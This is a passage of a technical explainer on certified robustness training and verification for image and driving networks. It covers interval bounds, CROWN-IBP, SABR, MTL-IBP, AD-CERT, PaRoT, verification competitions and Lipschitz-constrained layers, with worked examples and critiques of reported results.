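The zonotope bound is exact here only because both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged everywhere in the ball. If the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the zonotope needs an extra unknown to cover the bend in the function. With ε at 0.12, both sums can fall to −0.04, so both ReLUs are unstable. The usual zonotope approximation then gives a margin of about 0.047 to 0.56, against a true range of 0.06 to 0.54. This still certifies the prediction because the lower bound is positive, while the interval range widens to −0.1 to 0.78 and no longer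 rules out a negative margin.

The extra precision of zonotopes takes memory and time. A box stores two numbers for each node, while a zonotope stores a coefficient for every input value at every node. For a small CIFAR-10 image, that means 3,072 coefficients per node, plus more for the unstable ReLUs.

### From DiffAI to IBP training

In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced DiffAI, which trains networks on bounds from abstract interpretation and works with both boxes and zonotopes. The PaRoT framework takes the same approach. Other groups enclosed each ReLU between straight lines, a technique called linear relaxation. These bounds are tighter than boxes, but they can make training take hundreds of times longer, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019).

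Earlier results had suggested that good certified accuracy needed bounds that take more computation than simple interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues got better results with interval bounds after changing the training procedure.

The loss uses worst-case logits, with the correct label's logit at its lower bound and every other logit at its upper bound. For two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−margin). In the example, the loss is 0.554 on the original input, 0.644 at the worst input in the ball, and 0.744 at the interval bound. The 0.1 difference between the last two values comes only from the looseness of the box.

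Training can also bound the difference between two logits directly, instead of bounding each logit separately. Suppose the correct label's logit is 2h and the other label's is h, where h lies between 0 and 1. The separate limits are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, which allow a difference as low as −1. The actual difference is h, so it cannot be negative.

The last change was a schedule. The full loss combines ordinary and worst-case terms:

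loss = κ · CE(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case logits)

Training starts as ordinary training, with κ at 1 and ε at zero. The program then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises ε to its target. The boxes of an untrained network can be enormous at full ε, and Gowal and colleagues found that IBP training did not work well unless ε was raised gradually.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%. Computing the box takes only about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 for seven-step PGD and two minutes for a method that uses linear relaxation.

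IBP works because training changes the network until its boxes fit. The example network could be replaced by a simpler one:

margin = 2 · ReLU(x1 − 0.45)

This has the same margin everywhere in the ball, and intervals give its exact range of 0.1 to 0.5 because no terms have to cancel. Gowal and colleagues measured how tight interval bounds are on trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone proved 31.56% of test images robust, and a solver that needs far more computation raised that only to 32.04%. At 2/255 the gap was wider, with 44.12% proved by intervals and 50.02% by the solver.

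### Why looser bounds can train better networks

CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, compromises between two bounding methods by using boxes for the inner layers and a linear relaxation called CROWN for the final output. A later version bounds the loss directly, without a separate calculation for each label, which makes the method practical for data sets with many classes.

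Training with a tighter bound does not reliably give a better network. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with the same code, network design and verifier. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound than IBP, had slightly higher certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but lower certified accuracy at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

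The likely explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU from below with a straight line. It uses the line "output = input" if the input's range extends further above zero than below, and "output = 0" if it extends further below. A tiny change in the weights that shifts the range from [−0.20, 0.21] to [−0.21, 0.20] therefore switches the line and can make the bound jump, which the gradient does not reflect. IBP's bounds change continuously, although their slopes can change abruptly. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the difficulty to this kind of discontinuity, along with sensitivity and a lack of smoothness.

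Training also tightens the two kinds of bound to different degrees. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) produces networks on which box bounds are fairly accurate, and Melis and colleagues cite evidence that training on other bounds does not.

Tight bounds can still be useful for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) cites recent work in which networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, so the ranking may change if researchers can solve the optimisation problem.

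### What over-regularisation costs

IBP's boxes get looser with depth. Suppose ten layers each compute the difference and the sum of two values, as the first layer in the example does, and every ReLU passes its input on unchanged. After ten layers, the true radius is 32 times the original, but the radius IBP computes is 1,024 times the original.

Training can reduce the computed radius by shrinking weights, avoiding sums in which terms cancel, or switching nodes off. All three restrict what the network can compute, and the pressure to reduce the radius grows with ε. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, 2021) found that most nodes go dead during IBP training, which could leave the network with less capacity for its task.

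Training on guaranteed bounds greatly lowers clean accuracy. CTBENCH uses CNN7, a seven-layer network that has become the standard design for this research. With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowers this by less than three points at 2/255 and to 78.71% at 8/255. IBP training lowers it to 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

On more varied images, the clean accuracy of an IBP network can be too low for practical use. Gowal and colleagues trained a larger network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels, with ε = 1/255. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same design with ordinary training. Its certified accuracy was 6.13%, well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

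### Mixing search and bounds

Most methods since 2023 try to recover clean accuracy by training on something between the attack loss and the IBP loss.

SABR (2023) passes a much smaller box than the full ball through the network. It runs PGD to find a damaging input, then puts a small box around that input, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. In the worked example, PGD can find the input (0.5, 0.4), where the margin is 0.1. A box with a fifth of the original radius must be shifted so that its centre is at (0.52, 0.4). IBP on that box gives a lower bound of 0.06 on the margin, much closer to the true 0.1 than the −0.1 for the full ball.

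MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

With α at 0.5, the loss in the example would be 0.694, halfway between 0.644 and 0.744. Melis and colleagues use a similar average in AD-CERT, their 2026 method, with α at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet. When they lowered α on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the IBP term had too little weight to keep the network verifiable.

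These mixed losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss. SABR's small box leaves out most of the perturbation set, and MTL-IBP's average can fall below the true worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and certifying it requires a separate check after training.

### Proving robustness after training

Training needs a bound that takes little computation and is easy to optimise. Verification afterwards happens once per test image on fixed weights, so it can use slower and tighter bounds.

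Complete verifiers usually rely on branch and bound. When a bound cannot settle a problem, they divide the problem into smaller cases and compute a new bound for each. In the worked example, IBP cannot prove the result over the full range of x2, but it can once the range is cut into four equal pieces, because it gives a lowest margin of 0.05 in each piece.

Splitting the inputs works poorly for images because they have too many pixels, so verifiers commonly split on unstable ReLUs instead. Each split fixes one ReLU as either passing its input on or outputting zero, so a network with few unstable ReLUs is much easier to verify. This is why certified training helps and why the adversarially trained network in the first section had almost no certified accuracy.

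Melis and colleagues run their checks in order of how much computation they take. They first discard images that the network misclassifies, then run AutoAttack and discard those it successfully attacks. For the rest they try IBP, then CROWN, then a version of CROWN with adjustable bounding lines, and finally branch and bound. An image that is still unresolved after 1,000 seconds counts as uncertified.

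Trying several bounds makes sense because a generally tighter bound can be looser on a particular network. Lyu reports that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on networks trained with IBP, although it is always at least as tight as IBP when the bounding lines are well chosen.

The verifier can matter as much as the training method. One published MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 51.35% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 with bounds that take little compute, and 63.24% with complete verification. At ε = 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%. Comparing certified accuracies from different verifiers can therefore be misleading, particularly when ε is small.

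Complete verification is slow even on these small networks. Training with AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about seven hours on part of one graphics processor, and verifying the test images took about three days. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

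### Current results

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The first four rows show the settings with the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method after re-tuning it. The last two rows are from Melis and colleagues. TinyImageNet contains 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
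|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the best methods certify almost two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images and keep clean accuracy near 80%. At 8/255, the size used in most of the adversarial training results, they certify just over a third and misclassify almost half of the unperturbed images. An adversarially trained CNN7 reaches 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 78.95% clean accuracy. A developer who wants a proof at this size therefore gives up mostly clean accuracy.

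The SortNet network has a higher certified accuracy than the mixed methods at ε = 8/255 (40.39%) because its design limits how fast its output can change. It does much worse than they do at the two smaller values of ε. Randomised smoothing, a statistical way to certify a network, is another alternative to such bounds.

### How much the newer methods have gained

Mao and colleagues showed in CTBENCH that much of the apparent gain from newer methods came from comparing them with poorly tuned older ones. The original papers had suggested large and steady progress, with published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rising from 53.97% for CROWN-IBP to 63.24% for MTL-IBP.

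Kaulen and colleagues took this further by searching for and comparing each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other setting beats on both clean and certified accuracy at once. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single published result depends on which trade its developers preferred. For each method and perturbation size, an automatic optimiser tried 300 combinations of settings and scored them using bounds that take little compute. Complete verification then checked the most promising networks.

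After this tuning, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP at 2/255 shrank to 3.6 points. At 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and plain IBP from 2018 was among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. Part of the improvement in the older methods came from shifting gradually from ordinary to worst-case loss, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

On TinyImageNet, the re-tuning helped the newer methods more. In CTBENCH, SABR had a certified accuracy of 20.96%, below CROWN-IBP's 22.14%. Kaulen and colleagues raised SABR's to 28.86%, while CROWN-IBP's barely changed. SABR tended to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

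AD-CERT and CC-DIST both use distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The teacher here is an adversarially trained network. AD-CERT's loss is:

loss = (1 − α) · KL( teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x ) + α · IBP loss

The first term trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities as the teacher gives the original. Ordinary adversarial training rewards a larger margin however large it already is, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target, which may make the IBP term easier to satisfy. CC-DIST instead trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, and applies both the attack and the bounds to that comparison.

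Melis and colleagues tested AD-CERT and CC-DIST under the same conditions, with the same teacher. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images and CC-DIST 59.80%, though CC-DIST had the higher clean accuracy. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since CC-DIST's own published figure is 64.60%, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap.

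The AD-CERT paper describes its method as the state of the art for ReLU networks on every benchmark it tested. That claim relies mostly on the CTBENCH figures for older methods, and the re-tuned results weaken it. On TinyImageNet, re-tuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images, about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the next best method in the table by 0.48 points at 2/255 and 0.32 points at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to 0.5 points, because retraining a network from a different random start can change the result by that much.

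Almost all these certified accuracies are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new images, although each individual certificate remains valid. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at test results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they used separate validation images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

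## Guaranteed bounds applied to driving networks

Researchers had demonstrated certified training mostly on small image classifiers when two car-industry teams tried to apply it to driving. Cheng, at the parts supplier DENSO, trained a network to find the centre of the car's lane (*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, 2019). A year later, Ayers and colleagues at Five AI, a British self-driving software company, published PaRoT, a tool for applying certified training to existing networks.

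### How PaRoT converts an existing network

To use DiffAI, developers had to redefine their network in DiffAI's own classes, so a company had to rewrite production code and then maintain two versions of it. Many tools also handled only a few kinds of layer. PaRoT starts from a network written in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and builds the bound calculation automatically.

TensorFlow stores a network as a graph of operations, such as multiplying by the weights, adding the biases and applying a ReLU. PaRoT converts the graph as follows:

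1. It traces the graph backwards from the output to find every operation that lies on a path from the input image.
2. It replaces the image with a set of images, such as a box.
3. It moves forward from the input and replaces each operation with a version that takes a set and returns a set containing every possible result.
4. If an operation combines several branches, it waits until it has converted all of them.

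The converted network uses the same weights as the original, so training that tightens the bounds also changes the original network.

To add two branches with boxes, the program only has to add the centres and the radii. With zonotopes, it also has to check whether the branches depend on the same unknowns. If they do, it adds the matching coefficients, and terms can cancel as they did in the worked example in the previous section. If they don't, it keeps both lists of coefficients.

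PaRoT offers boxes and hybrid zonotopes, but not full zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope represents each number in the network with a centre, coefficients for the shared unknowns, and one error term of its own. It can save memory by tracking a few shared unknowns precisely and treating everything else as a box.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · loss at the worst corner + penalty on large weights

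The worst corner is the corner of the output box furthest from the correct answer. Ayers and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Gowal and colleagues had found gradual schedules important for training on boxes, but Ayers and colleagues left them to future work.

### Brightness, colour and wave patterns

An epsilon-ball lets every pixel vary separately, but a change in the light affects many pixels together. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) illustrates the problem with a handwritten digit. By its measure, the distance from the original was 17.16 for a brightened copy and 16.02 for a copy with random noise. A ball large enough to contain the brightened digit therefore also contains the noisy one, whose correct label is less clear.

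PaRoT has three built-in perturbation sets that avoid this:

- Brightness adds the same amount, up to ε, to every pixel.
- Per-channel shifts do the same for each colour channel separately.
- Fourier patterns add a mixture of smooth waves across the image, each with its own strength.

These sets can be far less demanding than the ball. If half the weights of the 10,000-pixel classifier from the first section are +0.01 and half are −0.01, brightening every pixel by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged because the contributions cancel, while an attacker with the full ball can shift it by 1.0. The hybrid zonotope can represent this difference because it records that one unknown controls all the pixels, but a box can't, since the smallest box around the brightness set is the ball itself.

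Ayers and colleagues included the Fourier patterns with traffic lights in mind. Low-frequency waves can represent markings or distortions on a physical light, whereas the fine patterns in typical adversarial examples may be lost in the ordinary variation of a real scene. In their published example, an ordinarily trained network classified a handwritten 2 as a 3 after a Fourier perturbation. After training against Fourier patterns with ε at 0.01, the network classified that image correctly, but one image doesn't show how often the training works.

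### PaRoT's results

The main experiments used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, and CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.007 (about 1.8/255). The table shows three of the twelve combinations of data set and network. ConvMed has two convolutional layers and ConvSuper has four. "Not verified" is the share of test images for which the bounds gave no proof. Certified accuracy is 100% minus that share.

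| Data set and network | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Ordinary | 0.6% | 1.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Box | 1.0% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | Hybrid zonotope | 1.0% | 1.6% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | Ordinary | 34.6% | 34.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | Box | 35.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | Hybrid zonotope | 34.4% | 34.6% | 96.4% |
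| CIFAR-10, ConvSuper | Ordinary | 34.4% | 35.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSuper | Box | 33.6% | 34.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSuper | Hybrid zonotope | 35.3% | 35.4% | 98.6% |

Box training worked well on the digits, where it lowered ConvSuper's clean accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, PaRoT's best result was 30.4% certified accuracy, with the box-trained ConvMed. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 44.12% with intervals alone, at a slightly larger ε. Box training ConvSuper on CIFAR-10 produced no proofs, possibly because the boxes in this larger network started out too loose for training to tighten without a gradual schedule.

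Hybrid zonotopes usually did worse than boxes, although they give tighter bounds. Ayers and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the result fits later evidence that tighter bounds can be harder to optimise.

The PGD figures show no benefit from the training. Of the 24 networks trained on bounds, 19 had a higher error under attack than the ordinary version of the same network, four had the same error and one had a lower error. The attack was probably too weak to be informative, since it did not reduce the accuracy of the ordinary ConvMed on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the figures are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test on 500 images. A test of that size measures an error rate of 35% only to within about two points.

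In a second experiment, Ayers and colleagues loaded a saved MNIST network and trained it further on boxes, which cut the share of unverified images from 100% to 14.80%. They list the retrained network's error as 2.88% on clean images and 1.47% under attack. The error under attack should never be lower than the clean error, because the perturbation set includes the unchanged image, so any clean image the network gets wrong also counts as an error under attack.

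The two figures may be in the wrong columns. If so, the error under attack rose from 2.30% to 2.88%, and the improvement that Ayers and colleagues report disappears. Or the test may have counted only the last image of each PGD search, which the network may happen to classify correctly. One CIFAR-10 network in the main experiments shows a smaller anomaly of the same kind, with 40.0% error on clean images and 39.8% under attack. Neither explanation affects the share of images verified.

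The driving application is a traffic light detector, which Ayers and colleagues say they trained with PaRoT. They show one photograph in which the detector finds the light and a subtly altered version, found with PaRoT, in which it fails. They don't report the detector's clean accuracy, error under attack or share of inputs verified in the main text or the appendix. Their released code has examples only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

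The adversarial photograph is evidence that the tool can find weaknesses in a real driving network, but not that training removes them. The 30 operations that PaRoT lists as supported for conversion include convolution and max pooling, but not image resizing or non-maximum suppression, the step in which many detectors discard duplicate boxes around the same object.

### A tolerance for lane position

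Cheng's network outputs a number, so he requires that number to stay within a tolerance Δ of the correct value. The tolerance could come from a contract between a car maker and a supplier, or from the limits of human labelling. In informal trials on images 1,280 pixels wide, two attempts to mark the lane centre in the same image commonly differed by 10 pixels.

He also applies the perturbation inside the network instead of to the image. The early layers process the image as usual and produce a list of numbers, or features. Training then puts a box of radius κ around those features and passes the box through the remaining layers, which gives a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the output. The loss measures how far these limits fall outside the tolerance:

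overflow = ½ × (distance of L from the tolerance range + distance of U from the tolerance range)

Suppose the correct lane centre is at pixel 360 and the tolerance Δ is 10, so answers from 350 to 370 are acceptable. If the computed limits are 345 and 372, they fall outside this range by 5 and 2 pixels, and the overflow is the average of the two, 3.5. Training minimises the mean squared overflow. When Δ and κ are both zero, this is the ordinary mean squared error, so a developer can start with ordinary training, introduce the tolerance and then increase κ.

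Boxes that start at a late layer pass through only a few layers, however deep the rest of the network is. Cheng also argues that a box around the features can cover changes to the whole image, such as distortion, which are hard to describe pixel by pixel.

The guarantee covers features, not pixels. If the loss reaches zero, then for any image whose features are within κ of a training image's features, the network's output is within Δ of that training image's label. Nobody knows which images those are, because the early layers have no bounds and may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Cheng also notes that the loss never gets close to zero in practice, and that even a loss of zero would guarantee little about road scenes far from the training data.

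Cheng's loss can also fall without the network becoming more robust to changes in the image. Nothing in the loss prevents training from making every feature ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. In a ReLU network, this rescaling leaves the answers unchanged, but a perturbation of size κ to the features moves the output only a tenth as far, so the loss falls.

He tested the method on highway photographs from the public TuSimple data set, cropped and reduced to 320×128 greyscale pixels. He trained 20 networks normally, then trained the best six for another ten passes through the data with the robust loss, using a Δ of 10 and a κ of 0.01. He then measured how large a one-step gradient attack had to be to move a previously correct answer by 80 pixels.

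In two of the six networks, a large share of images needed a stronger attack after robust training, while at least one network hardly changed. Average accuracy stayed about the same. A one-step attack is a weak test. The comparison networks also did not get ten extra passes of ordinary training, so part of any gain may come from the longer training. Cheng calls the evaluation initial and asks for tests on more data sets.

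### What verifiers can handle now

More recent work on driving networks has focused on verifying networks trained in other ways. Detectors are particularly hard to verify because their boxes can move, disappear or multiply. *VerifIoU* (2024) addresses the position of a single box, in a network that finds runways for aircraft. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover.

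A verifier can get a tighter bound on this ratio by bounding it as a whole than by bounding each step of the calculation separately. Suppose the correct box is a square with sides of 10 pixels, and the left and right edges of the predicted box can each lie up to 1 pixel too far to the right. The shared area is at least 90. If the verifier bounds each step separately, the total area could be as large as 120, giving a minimum IoU of 0.75. No single box has both that shared area and that total area, so the true minimum is higher, at 90/110, or about 0.82. If the requirement is 0.8, only a method that bounds the whole ratio at once can prove it. *VerifIoU* introduces such a method, but leaves YOLO (a common family of detectors) and non-maximum suppression to future work, and calls certified training for detection an open question.

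The annual competition for verification tools shows what sizes of networks and inputs researchers currently consider feasible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a YOLO detector with a much smaller network in place of its main feature extractor. Its input is 52×52 colour pixels, or 8,112 numbers, whereas an original TuSimple photograph has about 340 times as many. The tools must prove only that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, which would allow additional false detections.

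The competition's traffic-sign networks take images from 30×30 to 64×64 pixels and restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1. The 45 problems cover only nine photographs, each at five perturbation sizes. In another benchmark, a generator draws pictures of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the vehicle's distance. The verifier has to cover only the five numbers that control the generator, so some networks can be large, with up to 68 million parameters.

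Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, reduce the problem to one number per image. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car, then captured the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. A number s between 0 and 1 blends the two images:

blended image = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

The verifier divides the range of s into 16 pieces and computes how far the steering can drift in each. The networks pass if the average drift along the road stays below 0.84 degrees, a steering error that would take the car to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

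On a simulated highway, every verification result matched the test drives. On a second road with tighter bends, one network stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed verification. The verifier had found combinations of uneven fog or darkness that pushed the steering too far, and the test drives did not include such conditions.

Another network on that road left its lane in full-strength fog, although its average drift at full strength was only 69% of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to a drift of 101% of the limit at a strength of 0.41. But a weakness at 0.41 can't explain a failure at full strength, and the cause doesn't seem to show in the average drift. The team has not yet tested the car at intermediate strengths, and a blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like light fog.

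| Network | Input image | What can vary | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centre (Cheng) | 320×128, grey | Features at a late layer | On bounds |
| Steering (Ghalan and colleagues) | 84×28 on the highway, colour | Strength of the fog, darkness or low sun | Imitation of a larger network |
| Small YOLO detector (Ladner and colleagues) | 52×52, colour | Pixels | Adversarial |
| Traffic signs (Ladner and colleagues) | 30×30 to 64×64, colour | Pixels | Ordinary, with mostly two-valued weights |
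| Distance to a vehicle (Ladner and colleagues) | 32×32 or 64×64, generated | Five numbers | Together with the image generator |

The share of inputs that can be verified can also drop sharply as the perturbation grows. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes two six-layer driving networks, one to detect objects and one to choose an action. Together they must satisfy the rule that the car moves only if there is no red light and no stopped car in front. Over five increasing perturbation sizes, the share of test images verified fell from 96.82% to 92.68%, 82.64%, 6.21% and then zero.

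Most of these methods still cannot handle full-size detectors. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar images, describes verifying detectors such as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases with limited resources. *Position* (2025) notes that bounding methods could also handle few network designs until recently. Vision transformers are now common in large vision models, but the two that the competition uses to classify CIFAR-10 images have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. *COMMIT* (2024) uses sampling instead of passing bounds through the network to certify detectors that combine several sensors, but its guarantee is statistical.

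Larger networks make verification harder even when training succeeds. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255. The standard seven-layer network has 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, slightly above the best figure in the previous section. A wider version has higher clean accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The verifier timed out on 14.33% of the test images for the wider network, compared with 6.58% for the standard one, so the wider network may be just as robust.

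Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winning tool did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. A developer who relies on a certificate therefore also needs evidence that the software that produced it is correct.

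## Limiting how fast the output can change

Some training methods limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. A single limit holds for every possible input, including road scenes that nobody has tested, whereas a bound computed around one image guarantees nothing about the next image the camera takes.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function allows. In symbols, it is the smallest L for which:

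‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

All distances in this section are l2 lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

If a network outputs a number, L directly guarantees a limit on how far an image change can move that number. Suppose a network outputs the position of the lane centre in pixels and has an L of 5. For any image, a change would need an l2 length of more than 2 to move the output by more than 10 pixels.

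Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network in reasonable time, but an upper bound is easy to compute. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W stretches distances by at most W's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Adding a bias doesn't change distances, and a ReLU never stretches them. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair stretches them by at most 6. The product of the layers' maximum stretch factors is therefore an upper bound on L for the whole network.

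The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's true constant, because the layers may stretch their inputs in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100. But together they return positive values unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would have a bound of 10^20.

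In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on how fast a network's output can change and found them very large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) treat this finding as an early explanation of adversarial examples, although a large upper bound can't by itself show that a network is sensitive.

A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, can give a tighter bound by covering all the layers together, but it grows with the network and soon becomes impractical. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces the program with smaller, randomly projected constraints on each layer.

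### Penalties on the gradient

The cheapest way to reduce sensitivity is to penalise the input gradient during ordinary training:

loss = CE( f(x), y ) + λ · ‖gradient of CE with respect to x‖²

For a very small ε, the highest loss within an l2 distance ε of an image is roughly the loss at the image plus ε times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. Shortening this gradient therefore does approximately what adversarial training does, without a search. A broader version penalises the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Training then has to differentiate a gradient, which typically takes about one more backward pass, much less computation than a ten-step search.

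The penalty gives no guarantee because it only measures the slope at the training images. Suppose a network's margin depends on one input value x:

margin = 1 − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.01)

At a training image with x = 0, the slope is zero, so the penalty is also zero, even though raising x to 0.02 removes the whole margin. *Position* reports that researchers initially hoped regularisation and weight decay would stop attacks, but later work found them broadly ineffective.

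### From a constant to a certificate

For a classifier, a known L turns the lead of the top logit into a guaranteed radius. Suppose the map from image to logits has an L of 1, and the top two logits are 5.0 and 3.0, a difference of 2.0. The shortest move that closes this gap lowers the top logit by 1.0 and raises the runner-up by 1.0. That move has length √(1² + 1²) = √2. Since L is 1, the image has to change by at least as much as the logits do, so no change with an l2 length below 2.0/√2, about 1.41, can alter the class. In general:

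radius = (top logit − runner-up) / (√2 · L)

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the rule for other norms.

A large lead doesn't show that a prediction is robust unless L is also known, because multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the lead and L by 100. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with an L of at most 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

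The certificate needs only the logits, so a vehicle could calculate a radius for every camera frame with almost no extra computation. This removes the problem of untested inputs that Katz and colleagues raised, although the certified label can still be wrong. The certificate also doesn't reveal tampering because, as *Position* points out, an image someone has already altered can have its own certificate.

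### Layers that cannot stretch distances

The product bound becomes useful if every layer has a constant of at most 1, because the whole network's constant is then at most 1 too. Researchers call such networks one-Lipschitz.

Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm is enough to satisfy the limit, but it can weaken the signal. If a matrix scales one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, the division reduces those factors to 1 and 0.01. After a few such layers, little of the signal in the second direction would remain. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

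The two-input network that interval bounds failed to certify shows why equal stretching helps. Its first layer multiplies all distances by √2, and its second stretches them by at most √2, which gives a bound of 2. The true constant is also 2. The margin at the original input was 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15, exactly the distance at which the margin reaches zero. (The margin is a single number here, so the formula has no √2.)

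Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes W towards orthogonality. Training usually stops short of it, so L can still exceed 1.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. One example is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions this always gives a rotation, and training only changes its angle.
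- The optimiser moves W along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that W stays orthogonal after every update.

With many of the formulas, a developer can compute W once after training and store it, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. But some versions for convolutions need Fourier transforms in every layer each time the network runs.

Convolutions are difficult for another reason. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse the sign of its values. Instead of using convolutions, their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It also replaces the ReLU, which sets negative values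 to zero, with a function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

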